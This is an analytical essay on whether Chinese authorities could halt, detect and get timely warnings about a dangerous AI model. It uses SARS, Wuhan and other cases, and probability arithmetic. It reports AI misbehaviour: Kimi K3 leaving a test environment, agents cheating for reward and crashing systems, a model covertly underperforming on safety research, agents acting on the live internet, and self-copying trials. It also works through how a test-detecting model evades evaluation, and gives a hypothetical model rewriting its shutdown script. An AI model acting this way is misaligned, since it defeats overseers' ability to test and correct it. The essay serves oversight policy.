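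A dangerous model is much harder to stop once it has been copied. Suppose each copy is in a different place, and officials have a 95% chance of finding and deleting any one of them. Their chance of deleting every copy falls to about 60% with ten copies (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% with fifty. This treats the searches as independent, which is too pessimistic if the lab keeps a good inventory and too optimistic if somebody is hiding copies. Keeping that inventory is company safety work, or at least company security work, so even simple enforcement by the state depends partly on the company.

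### When there are only hours

Time may limit the state more than law does. It acted against Didi in two days and Ant in ten, which is fast for a government, but officials had already been worried about both companies for a while. The nuclear freeze also came quickly, after five days, but waiting another week would have done no harm.

The party-state can sometimes do better. Early on January 23, 2020, the Wuhan authorities announced that they would close the city's transport links, and they did so about eight hours later, at 10 a.m. Few governments could have done that in a city of 11 million people. But the virus had already been spreading for weeks, and the authorities only had to close stations, airports and roads, which were easy to locate. Eight hours into an AI crisis, officials might still be trying to learn which model was involved.

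For a slow crisis in a single domestic lab, with unpublished weights and managers who cooperate, 95% therefore seems a fair guess, maybe even a little low. It is much too high for a model with published weights, and too high for one that has been copying itself for a day. In a fast crisis, the state may contribute most beforehand, by making labs install a way to stop their own models within minutes and punishing those that don't. That is still a use of state power, but it depends on the company having competent people on duty at all hours.

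### What would show that the power is real

The best evidence that the Chinese state can stop an AI company in time would be a case in which regulators ordered a lab to stop a large training run for safety reasons, and the lab did so within hours and accounted for every checkpoint. That would resolve much of the disagreement. The government might keep such a case secret, so the lack of a public example is only mild evidence that it has never happened.

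A drill would be nearly as informative if nobody warned the lab. An official would call during a real run, and observers would time how long the chips took to go idle. The organizers could also hide a harmless copy of the model in the company's systems beforehand and see whether the search team found it. An announced drill with a model whose location everyone knew would mostly test whether officials could reach the lab by phone.

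Changes in the rules would also matter. Regulators could end the exemption for internal development, require labs to register training runs above a certain size, or name the person at each data center who must answer an emergency order. For the size threshold, they could use the 10²⁶ operations in the draft export rules. They currently plan to apply that threshold only when the technology leaves the country, so a lab could pass it at home without having to tell anyone.

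## Could regulators detect a dangerous model without the company's help?

A Chinese lab can train a very large model domestically without telling anyone, so officials need another way to learn that it has built something dangerous. Under their current rules, they learn a fair amount about the chatbots available to the Chinese public but little about what happens before launch. Several state-backed institutes in China test models for severe risks, but there is no public sign that any of them has examined another developer's model before release.

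### What the rules let officials see

Officials take the CAC's security assessment of public chatbots seriously. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC reviewers had gone to AI companies' offices to put questions to their models, and that one company needed months and a second attempt to pass. The CAC therefore already has experience testing models on site and delaying a launch.

Chinese regulators don't routinely assess a model that stays inside the lab, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts research and internal use. As worded, the article also exempts services sold only to customers abroad. A lab could therefore use thousands of copies of a new model for its own research, and rent the model to foreign companies, without an assessment under the Measures.

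At least one set of rules covers the development of some AI systems as well as their launch. Since December 2023, China's research ethics rules have required an additional expert review for a short list of risky projects. *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives the two entries on AI: models that can mobilize the public or guide "social consciousness", and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health. But the company's own ethics committee does the first review, so officials hear about a project only if the company decides that it belongs on the list. A general-purpose model may not look like a decision-making system for a risky setting, even if it later becomes one.

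The assessment before launch is also poorly suited to detecting catastrophic risks. Companies prepare for it with GB/T 45654, an April 2025 standard that lists 31 risks, none of which concerns catastrophe. Eight are kinds of forbidden content, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, seven are violations of people's rights, and two are inaccurate or unreliable answers. The closest is probably the promotion of terrorism, but a model could refuse every request to praise terrorists and still help someone make a chemical weapon.

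The two kinds of testing need very different pass marks. Under an earlier version of the standard, from February 2024, companies were to write at least 2,000 test questions and make sure that at least 90% of the answers in a sample were acceptable. That is reasonable for tactless remarks about history, but a model that gave real help with one pathogen request in ten would pass and be extremely dangerous. The questions also check what a model is willing to say to an ordinary user, while a dangerous-capability evaluation has to find out what the model can do for someone who tries hard to get dangerous help from it.

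Recent changes have made little difference. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI that calls for stronger monitoring of security risks, as China Services Info's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* reports. The article gives future testing rules a basis in national law but sets no test or threshold. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the authorities have moved from writing rules to supervising companies. The rules it describes for 2026 cover agents, companion services, deepfakes and the labeling of AI content, all of which a regulator can examine from outside the company.

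### The law that officials have promised

A broader law could bring unreleased models under supervision. At a press conference on November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. In Caixin's account, Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke instead describes a plan for legislation covering the full life cycle. The difference may matter because many Chinese standards, including GB/T 45654, are formally voluntary. Labs would not have to follow a standard for internal development unless a law, or at least a registration process like the one for chatbots, required it.

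China still had no national law devoted to AI the day after the press conference, Caixin noted. That same day, leaders of the National People's Congress reviewed the bills for its November session, Xinhua reported. The bills covered Antarctica, water and cross-border corruption, among other subjects, and one would amend the Emergency Response Law and 14 other laws. AI came up only in an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

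Officials have made similar promises before. The State Council listed an AI law among the drafts it was preparing for the legislature in its 2023 and 2024 plans, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said research on AI legislation would speed up that year. In May the State Council put faster work on a comprehensive law on its agenda again, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The Straits Times reports that a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, repeated the message at the United Nations in August. A law within a year or two is quite possible, but planning around one would be unwise.

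Even a good law might leave officials dependent on the companies. Zhang and colleagues describe two foreign sets of rules that apply to models before launch. The European Union's code of practice calls for lighter tests at "trigger points" during development, set by measures such as the computing power used so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to send state officials summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. In both cases the government receives results that the company produced. A similar Chinese law would be worth having because it would give the CAC much more information about company safety work, but it would not replace that work.

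### Who could do the testing

The state would need its own testers to detect dangers without a company's help. The obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its leaders present it as China's version of the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), found that it was a network of existing institutions rather than a stand-alone agency. It did not test models itself, and its main job was to represent China abroad. Its exact relationship with the government was unclear, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University.

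They think this structure spared the government from "picking winners" among rival institutes. That is convenient at a summit, but in an AI crisis somebody would have to decide which institute got access to the model and whose verdict counted. It would be better to settle that beforehand.

Some of the network's members do test models. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, reported on fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills got complete attack code from the models. That is a sensible concern because it is close to the question of how much a model adds to what an amateur could do alone. All three developers publish the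 weights of many of their models, so CAICT may not have needed permission to run its tests.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has examined catastrophic risk more closely. In July 2025 it published results for a range of Chinese and foreign models, measured against the yellow and red lines in its own framework. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most of them had already passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. It called for more detailed work before drawing firmer conclusions, a candid answer that would probably frustrate an official who needed to decide quickly.

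A Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University has done the work most closely related to loss of control. Thorbecke reports that the lab tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of losing human control were already appearing and could be measured. Fudan researchers had already reported in December 2024 that an open-weight model from Meta copied itself in 50% of trials and one from Alibaba in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the result shows that the models could copy themselves but gives little evidence that they were inclined to.

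| Body | What it is | Published testing | Own power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Research institute under the industry ministry | Fifteen code-generating models, two rated high risk | None known |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed nonprofit that also builds models | Chinese and foreign models, against its yellow and red lines | None known |
| Shanghai lab with Fudan ties | Safety research group | Five open-weight models, for precursors of loss of control | None known |
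| CnAISDA | Network of institutes and universities | None of its own | None known |

Each body's staffing and spending on this work are not public, and there is no public record of any of them having access to other developers' unreleased models. Singer and colleagues say the quality and nature of the members' evaluations are "sometimes unclear". They also mention a third member that tests models, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The members' tests range from whether a model damages China's national image to whether it could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Work on the state-led benchmark that Chen reported began only around July 2026.

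Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes its technical credibility as world-leading. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and it has tested unreleased American models because the companies let it. By contrast, China's CAC could probably get almost any domestic model it asked for, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever asked for an unreleased one to look for catastrophic abilities, or who would examine it. A ministry could quickly lend CAICT its authority, but skill is harder to supply, and it is hard to judge from the public record whether CAICT could do the work.

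### The Kimi K3 case

No Chinese authority was involved in the best recent example of outsiders finding a problem in a Chinese model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model's hacking ability.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading models averaged 28.5. But it finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone told it to and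 gave it a way in. Two foreign governments had a usable warning about a Chinese model four days before anyone could download it.

The more famous finding came on August 7 from Frontier Security, a private company in the United States. Its researchers reported that K3 had got past the limits of a test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The environment came from testing software that AISI publishes for anyone to use. AISI disputed Frontier Security's version, though later accounts sometimes give the impression that AISI discovered the escape. National Business Daily's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) reports that an AISI spokesperson called Frontier Security's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, and blamed how the company had set up the software. Frontier Security answered that it had used the default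 settings.

Both could be partly right. A model may not need much skill to leave a poorly sealed test environment, but the gap alone does not make it leave. K3 did not attack anyone else's systems. Matt Fredrikson, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and runs another AI security company, told reporters he was not surprised, because a model with a goal and no clear boundaries may well find its own way to the answer.

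No Chinese authority seems to have responded publicly. National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, asked Moonshot for comment, but the company declined. The article quotes no regulator, though it mentions that 29 members of the US House of Representatives had written to OpenAI about its own incidents. Those lawmakers had more reason to complain, because OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. Chinese officials may also have contacted Moonshot privately. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they did not care, but nothing in the episode suggests that they had found the behavior first.

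Moonshot had known about something similar for some time. In its technical report of July 27, eleven days before Frontier Security's announcement, the company wrote that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat to earn their reward in training. In early experiments, the agents' unexpected actions had repeatedly crashed the underlying system. Moonshot moved them into more strictly isolated virtual machines, partly to keep giving them room to explore.

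This supports the view that people inside the company are the first to learn how a model behaves. It fits less well with the idea that this knowledge belongs to the safety staff. The people who noticed may have been engineers who wanted their training runs to stop crashing, and a company with no safety team would still employ them. Competent engineers would therefore detect some behavior without a safety team, but only the kind that breaks things. A model that did worse on a test than it could have would crash nothing, and an engineer with no interest in safety would have little reason to investigate.

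### What company teams miss

The companies with the largest safety teams don't set a very high standard either. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly missed a model doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Government testers have similar accidents. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's finding that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test.

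A company will therefore miss some serious problems even when it looks for them, and state evaluators should be judged against that imperfect record. If in-house teams catch perhaps half of the serious problems, a state evaluator that catches a third could still be useful.

In-house teams mainly have better access. They can compare today's model with a copy saved last month, read the record of what it did in training, and run a version that has not learned to refuse. The last matters because when a finished model refuses to help an outsider with a pathogen, the outsider still doesn't know whether it could. For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which required the companies' cooperation.

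Anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Because Chinese companies often publish their weights, the country's institutes have unusually deep access to many of its best models, for free and without having to negotiate. Under Chinese standards, outside evaluators and security researchers are expected to test and audit open models, The Straits Times reports. Unfortunately, this access begins only when the weights are published, and by then the model can't be recalled. It also covers fewer of the most advanced models as companies keep their strongest ones closed, which Alibaba now does.

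### Could the state catch up in a few days?

Someone who trusts state power may argue that the state does not need to keep experts on staff. It could seize a suspicious model, summon the best researchers from Tsinghua, Fudan and Moonshot's rivals the next day, and find out within a week or two whether the model is dangerous. No court would delay it, and few of the researchers would refuse.

This reply is stronger than the party's critics usually allow. The joint test of K3 shows that outsiders can learn something useful about an unfamiliar model within seven days of its launch. China has enough researchers, and good tests of hacking skill and dangerous biological knowledge are public. If officials already suspected that a particular model posed a familiar kind of danger, a team of drafted researchers could probably tell them within two weeks whether to worry.

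But officials call in experts only after something makes them suspicious. If only the developer has used a model, whatever makes officials suspicious would have to come from inside the company.

The state has people inside AI companies through party committees, and the Ministry of State Security can recruit informants or read engineers' messages. This could be very effective at catching a lab that hid a bad test result, but much less so if the lab never ran the test, because informants can pass on only what somebody at the company has found out. State surveillance therefore also becomes less useful when company safety work disappears.

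The speed of the K3 test is also somewhat misleading. The testers used existing benchmarks and an existing simulated network, looked only at hacking, and ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their overall estimate of K3's ability on a single benchmark and gave it a wider margin of error than those of other models. Concordia AI's broader study of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about three months after the version it tested. Nobody was rushing Concordia, but three months may be closer to the normal pace of such work than a week. Some tests can't go much faster even if the government orders it. For example, testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory work requires recruiting novices and waiting while they do the work.

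Time also matters because models may behave differently when they detect a test, as TC260 has warned and as V4 Pro may have done. Suppose a model detects 60% of tests and has a dangerous habit that appears only when it doesn't detect a test, in one out of five such runs. If detection is random from run to run, each test run has an 8% chance of exposing the habit (0.4 × 0.2), and 50 runs will expose it about 98% of the time. Testers with enough time could then compensate for the model's ability to detect tests by doing more runs.

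It is more likely that the model recognizes a particular kind of test, and then recognizes it every time. In that case there is a 60% chance that the testers' one design is useless. Fifty runs will catch the habit only about 40% of the time, and five thousand runs will do no better. What helps is variety. With five different designs, each with a separate 40% chance of fooling the model, the testers would catch the habit about 92% of the time:

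1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

A team that arrived on Tuesday might have one or two good designs by the weekend. Its danger is then false comfort. If officials thought there was a 5% chance that the model had the habit, a clean result from one design should lower that only to about 3%:

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 0.03

Five clean results would lower the probability to about 0.4%. These numbers are invented, and real tests would overlap enough that five clean results would lower it by less. A minister who read "no dangerous behavior found" after a week of testing would probably be more reassured than a fall from 5% to 3% justifies. An experienced evaluator would know to warn the minister about this, which is one reason to have experienced evaluators in place before an emergency.

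Finding experts to draft would also be difficult. University groups and state institutes have trained some, but many of the others with recent practice on frontier models work for developers or for firms that developers pay, such as the one DeepSeek hired. If Chinese companies did no safety work, fewer people in the country would have the skills to help.

Independent detection is still possible, and it wouldn't be very expensive. If the state placed six evaluators in each of the nine companies that SemiAnalysis counted, and kept a hundred more people building new tests, it would need about 150 staff, which China could afford many times over. The staff would need continuous access to training records and unreleased models, and legal backing that isn't limited to the public launch. With a few years of practice, they might do as well as the companies' own teams, and they would have less reason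 to overlook an inconvenient result.

Until it has such a corps, the state's chances of detecting a dangerous model depend heavily on where the model is. For an open-weight model with a familiar danger, Chinese institutes could probably find the problem within weeks, though copies would be abroad by then. For a closed model on a public service, they would have a fair chance, especially if its users got into trouble first. For a model that works only inside its developer's own systems and hides some of its abilities, a 5% chance of noticing seems about right and may be too high. That was the figure in the earlier invented example for a state with no company safety staff to rely on.

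## Would warnings reach the leaders who can act?

If someone does notice a dangerous model, that person is probably an engineer, while the people who could halt a prominent lab over its home province's objections are in Beijing. The warning has to pass from the engineer to a manager, then to a local official, then to Beijing. In an earlier invented example, a warning had a 0.7 chance of getting through, which is about right if each handoff works 90% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). If each works only 70% of the time, about a third of warnings arrive (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

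### Why bad news gets stuck

Chinese leaders can't inspect every city themselves, so they judge local officials partly by figures that those officials supply. In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2014) looked for signs of manipulation by comparing reported economic growth with growth in electricity use in 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. Officials have a reason to inflate economic growth figures, which can affect their promotions, but few people look at electricity figures. In years when a province changed its governor or party secretary, the gap between the two growth rates widened by about one percentage point. The estimate is imprecise, and exaggerating good news differs somewhat from hiding a danger. But during the Great Leap Forward, local officials overstated the grain harvest, the central government took its usual share of the reported total, and farmers starved because they had too little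 left to eat.

Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, have more direct evidence from a monitoring agency's internal messages to senior officials. The agency was supposed to tell its superiors about complaints that citizens posted online. According to Stanford University (2018), complaints that accused city officials of misconduct were less likely to go up the hierarchy than complaints about pollution or education. So officials do pass on some bad news, but hold back more of what could incriminate them or their colleagues.

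A warning about an AI model could disappear without anyone telling a lie. Suppose an engineer finds that a model has rewritten its shutdown script. It might be a bug, so the engineer tells the manager about "unexpected behavior" in a test. The manager doesn't want inspectors in the building a month before launch, and tells the city government that the company is fixing a technical problem. The city, which has given the company cheap land and praised it in speeches, mentions steady progress on safety in its monthly summary to Beijing.

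Each person in that chain may be acting sensibly. The manager makes the same kind of calculation as party leaders deciding on a halt, but with different stakes, and reports the danger when

q × D > F

where q is again the probability that the model is dangerous, D is the manager's punishment if the danger is real and the silence comes to light, and F is the trouble that a report causes immediately. If q is 2% and D is 20 times F, the manager keeps quiet. Leaders who stood to lose a thousand times the cost of a halt would want to act on the same 2%, but they never hear about it.

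Harsher punishment for concealment raises D and should help. Punishing officials for having a problem at all raises F, and makes silence more attractive.

China's leaders know that their information is unreliable. Wallace quotes a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007 in which Li Keqiang, later premier, called economic growth figures "man-made" and preferred to watch electricity, rail cargo and bank loans. Xi Jinping warned in 2013 against ranking officials by growth alone, as Thornton recounts in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, a review of Wallace's later book. Leaders have no comparable indicators for AI danger.

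Leaders can also make the problem worse through the people they appoint. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a theory in which repression makes the consequences of losing power worse for a ruler. The ruler therefore values loyalty over competence, makes more mistakes, and ends up poorly informed. The theory describes autocracies in general and doesn't establish how well informed Xi is.

### SARS, 2002–2003

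Yanzhong Huang, who studies Chinese health policy, reconstructs the concealment of SARS in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). The conflicting case counts of April 9, 2003, come from the Hoover Institution.

- **Mid-November 2002:** The earliest known patient falls ill in Guangdong province.
- **January 27, 2003:** Experts send the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret". For three days, nobody with permission to open it is available.
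- **February 11:** After rumors spread by text message, Guangdong officials announce 305 cases. Twelve days later, the provincial propaganda bureau stops the coverage again.
- **April 2:** Premier Wen Jiabao chairs a cabinet meeting that declares SARS under effective control, on the basis of a health ministry briefing.
- **April 9:** A vice minister reports 22 cases in Beijing. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, says publicly that he knows of at least 120 in three hospitals.
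- **April 17:** The Politburo Standing Committee demands accurate reports. Three days later, the health minister and Beijing's mayor lose their posts.
- **June 24:** The World Health Organization (WHO) lifts its advice against travel to Beijing.

Secrecy rules caused much of the harm. Any infectious disease outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, and the "top secret" label kept Guangdong from warning other provinces. When a Beijing hospital admitted the capital's first patient in March, its doctors knew little about the disease. Beijing's city government hid the scale of the outbreak from the party leadership, partly to avoid disrupting the annual session of the national legislature.

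Some of the failures were not cover-ups. The secret report did not mention that the disease was very contagious, apparently because its writers did not know. Army hospitals kept their figures from the health ministry because they had a separate chain of command.

Officials rushed to obey once the Politburo gave its order on SARS, which killed 349 people in mainland China. Beijing had quarantined 18,000 people by May 7, and the government had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials by the end of the month. But Huang notes that higher officials also made local ones sign pledges of personal responsibility for cases in their areas, which gave the local officials a new reason to lie.

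The government then built an online system that let hospitals report suspicious cases to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) without going through local officials. In the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, a former deputy director of the agency says the system cost 730 million yuan (roughly $100 million) and worked well for bird flu and plague.

### Wuhan, 2019–2020

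By 2019, China seemed unusually well prepared for another disease like SARS. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) describes a national exercise that July in which health officials rehearsed their response to an imported coronavirus. A few months earlier, the head of China CDC, George Gao, had said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. The account below draws mainly on Yang and on Huang's *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*.

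- **December 27, 2019:** Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, reports several unexplained pneumonia cases to her hospital, which informs the district's disease control center.
- **December 30:** Wuhan's health commission forbids anyone to release information without approval. Gao learns of the outbreak from social media.
- **Early January 2020:** Police make Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who warned former classmates, sign a statement that he spread false information.
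- **January 9–12:** Provincial officials delete two cases that a hospital has reported, then require provincial approval for every new one.
- **January 19:** Visiting experts learn that one patient has infected 14 health workers at a Wuhan hospital.
- **January 20:** Zhong Nanshan, who leads the experts, announces on television that the virus spreads between people.
- **January 23:** The authorities lock down Wuhan.

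Local officials blocked the online reporting system, which was meant to bypass them. Accounts of these weeks differ on how much doctors used it. Huang writes that Wuhan entered some cases between January 3 and 10, and that direct reporting then stopped for two weeks. The University of Chicago's *A professor's unique position helps him unravel the early days*, an article about Yang's book on the outbreak, says that nobody activated the system for the new virus.

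Officials in Beijing had some information about the outbreak, but the leadership apparently did not know the most important fact, that people were infecting each other. National health authorities sent a team to Wuhan on December 31, and several laboratories soon had the virus's genetic sequence. Xi gave instructions about the outbreak at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on January 7. The instructions are not public, but Huang infers that Xi wanted to contain the disease without spoiling the New Year holiday.

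Yang blames mistaken thinking as well as suppression. Experts gave too much weight to the theory that patients had caught the virus at a seafood market. Local officials built this theory into the reporting criteria, so hospitals generally could not report patients with no link to the market, whose cases would have shown the theory to be wrong. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it counted a model's behavior as an incident only when a customer had suffered harm. TC260's emergency guide might encourage this because it bases severity levels on damage.

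Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated the cost of delay in a study that later appeared in *Nature*. They simulated the epidemic with mobile phone data on people's movements and records of when patients fell ill. The University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020) gives the figures from the preprint:

| When China introduced its controls | Estimated cases by the end of February |
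|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer |
| Actual dates | about 114,000 |
| One week later | 3 times as many |
| Three weeks later | 18 times as many |

On January 2, three weeks before the lockdown, a genetic test ordered by a Wuhan hospital came back showing a new coronavirus related to SARS. According to the model, if the government had acted on that result, China would have had fewer than 6,000 cases by the end of February.

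These estimates are rough. Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, a review of the study, points out that the model assumes perfect isolation of every detected patient and may greatly underestimate the size of the epidemic. Still, a week's delay would be expected to have a large effect when cases were nearly tripling each week.

In the model, finding and isolating patients early prevented the most cases, and restricting contact between people prevented nearly as many. Bans on travel between cities prevented the fewest, because the virus had already left the province by the time they began. Closing Wuhan's stations and airports, the most famous display of state power in the episode, probably mattered less than finding patients.

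### The gene-edited babies and the Wenzhou crash

Regulators had no warning to suppress in the case of He Jiankui, the scientist who edited human embryos. He Jiankui began recruiting couples in Shenzhen in 2017, and official investigators later found that he had forged an ethics approval and deliberately evaded supervision. A few foreign scientists knew of his plans, but apparently none told the Chinese authorities. On November 25, 2018, *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project, and he announced the birth of twin girls. Health officials ordered an investigation within about a day, and on November 29 the science ministry told him to stop. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China since 2021.

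This case is probably the closest parallel to a private AI lab that hides a project. The state had all the powers it needed and used them almost immediately, but the girls had already been born.

Two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou on July 23, 2011, killing 40 people. Survivors and onlookers posted about it online within minutes, so leaders knew very quickly. Propaganda officials told newspapers to use official accounts and not look into the causes. On July 28, Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site and promised an open investigation, yet the next night another order forced editors to pull pages they had already prepared. On August 10, the government suspended approvals for new railway lines. In December, investigators blamed badly designed signaling equipment that the railway ministry had put into service without proper checks, and recommended punishment for 54 people.

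Censors in this case kept information from the public, not from leaders in Beijing. The warnings that failed to reach those leaders should have come earlier, from whoever knew that the signals had not been properly checked. They worked under a ministry that built, ran and supervised the railways and wanted the lines open quickly. The government abolished the ministry in 2013.

### What the cases have in common

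In all four cases, the central government moved fairly fast once the problem was impossible to deny:

| Case | How the problem came into the open | What Beijing did next |
|---|---|---|
| SARS | Text messages, the WHO and a retired surgeon | Demanded accurate reports 8 days after the surgeon spoke out |
| Wuhan | Visiting experts and cases abroad | Locked down the city 3 days after the experts' announcement |
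| He Jiankui | A journalist | Ordered an investigation in about a day |
| Wenzhou | Social media posts | Suspended new railway approvals after 18 days |

In all of these cases, the problem came to light through surgeons, journalists, visiting professors or the disaster itself, not through the official reporting channel. This is partly because of how examples are chosen, since people rarely write about warnings that arrived on time. The reporting system worked for bird flu and plague, which shows that warnings do get through, at least for diseases that officials already know. For AI, this suggests that a clear result on a standard hacking test would reach leaders more easily than a strange observation about a model's motives.

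The response was also faster in the second epidemic. The Politburo gave its order on SARS 80 days after the top-secret report. In Wuhan, the public announcement that the virus spread between people came 24 days after Zhang Jixian's first report. That was less than a third of the time, but the new virus spread so easily that the improvement was not enough.

To its credit, China changed its rules or practices after each case. But as with coal mining, it learned from harm that had already happened, which works only if the first harm is survivable. The country could survive SARS and a train crash. Covid-19 went on to kill millions of people worldwide, most of them long after Wuhan had reopened. If the first unmistakable sign of a dangerous AI were an engineered pathogen, a quick correction in Beijing would help much less.

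### What could block a warning about AI

Censorship already limits the Chinese debate about AI. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that censors have removed articles calling for access to foreign AI tools, and others warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. After Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized surveillance and a planned national digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The government has also dismantled most of the independent groups that could turn private worries into public pressure. People can still complain about scams and job losses, particularly if they present these as problems for responsible government to solve.

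Most of Wang's examples concern criticism of the state's own policies. Publishing worries about runaway AI is evidently acceptable, since the party's own theory journal has done so. Chinese newspapers covered Kimi K3's escape from its test environment, and Concordia AI published DeepSeek's poor results on shutdown. So there is no general ban on bad news about Chinese models. Restrictions might tighten in an emergency if a named company had caused real harm and officials feared panic. Censors in Wuhan began deleting phrases such as "Wuhan Unknown Pneumonia" on December 31, the day the city first reported the cases.

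Local officials may be a bigger obstacle than censors. During SARS, provincial governments controlled the staff and budgets of their health bureaus, so the health ministry could do little more than advise them. AI companies register their chatbots first with a provincial office of the CAC, which works under provincial leaders who want their leading local company to succeed. Officials in that office might be afraid to tell Beijing that the company had built something dangerous.

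Beijing has dealt with local officials hiding problems before. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to lower the readings, and courts later convicted them. The central government has since sent inspection teams to the provinces to check on local officials. A similar team could visit AI labs, although it would need people who could recognize when a lab had manipulated its safety tests.

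An engineer might also go directly to the authorities. Chinese law offers whistleblowers some protection, so Hannah Kelley's claim that they have essentially none is too strong as a description of the law. The revised Emergency Response Law requires officials to keep the identities of people who report failures confidential and to protect their legal rights. In September 2019, the State Council promised generous rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. But less than four months later, the Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness.

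China now gives people who report diseases better protection. Yang describes a 2025 law on public health emergencies that introduced immunity for those who report, and a 2026 measure that rewards the first person to report signs of a major outbreak. Provincial authorities must also offer hotlines and online accounts for reporting. Chinese AI engineers seem to have nothing comparable, whereas California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. A Chinese engineer could argue that a model that sabotages its own shutdown is a major hidden risk. The employer could answer that the engineer had leaked trade secrets, and no AI rule determines which argument would prevail.

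Executives have their own reasons to be cautious. Wang thinks the travel ban on the Manus founders and Jack Ma's long absence from public life have taught company leaders not to look too independent. But Ma's offense was a public speech. A quiet report to the CAC might earn a company some goodwill, though officials might also respond by closing its lab.

### Fewer labs and more attention

Defenders of party control can reply that warnings would reach leaders much more easily about AI than about disease. China has thousands of hospitals but perhaps a dozen companies that could build a frontier model, and the leaders in Beijing know their founders by name. A minister could telephone a founder directly and bypass the usual reporting chain. AI also already has the leadership's attention, as the Politburo study session of April 2025 showed, while public health before SARS was neglected and had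 a weak ministry.

The small number of labs is a real advantage. With so few companies, Beijing could give every safety team a direct line to a central office, at almost no cost. Suppose the ordinary chain delivers 34% of warnings and the direct line would independently deliver 30%. Together they would deliver about 54%, because a warning fails only if both routes do:

1 − (0.66 × 0.70) ≈ 0.54

A dozen AI labs are easier to monitor than thousands of hospitals, but they are also easier to keep quiet. COVID-19 spread to many places, and officials in Wuhan could not silence doctors in Hong Kong or stop Thailand from finding a case. If a company develops a dangerous model, the only witnesses may be a few dozen of its own employees, who may also own shares in it.

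Leaders' attention to a risk does not guarantee that warnings will reach them in time. Xi told officials in January 2018 to guard against major infectious diseases such as SARS, and they spent the next two years inspecting and rehearsing. News of the outbreak in Wuhan still reached the leadership late. With AI, leaders have also made it clear that they want rapid growth. A provincial official asked for both safety and growth can safely please Beijing by reporting more AI companies and no accidents.

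Leaders could change this by publicly rewarding someone for a false alarm. If a lab stopped a training run over a suspicion that proved wrong, and its managers and local officials were promoted anyway, F would fall for everyone else in the industry. China's new rewards for disease reports don't go quite that far, because the authorities pay only for reports they have confirmed.

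## Would leaders halt development while competing with the United States?

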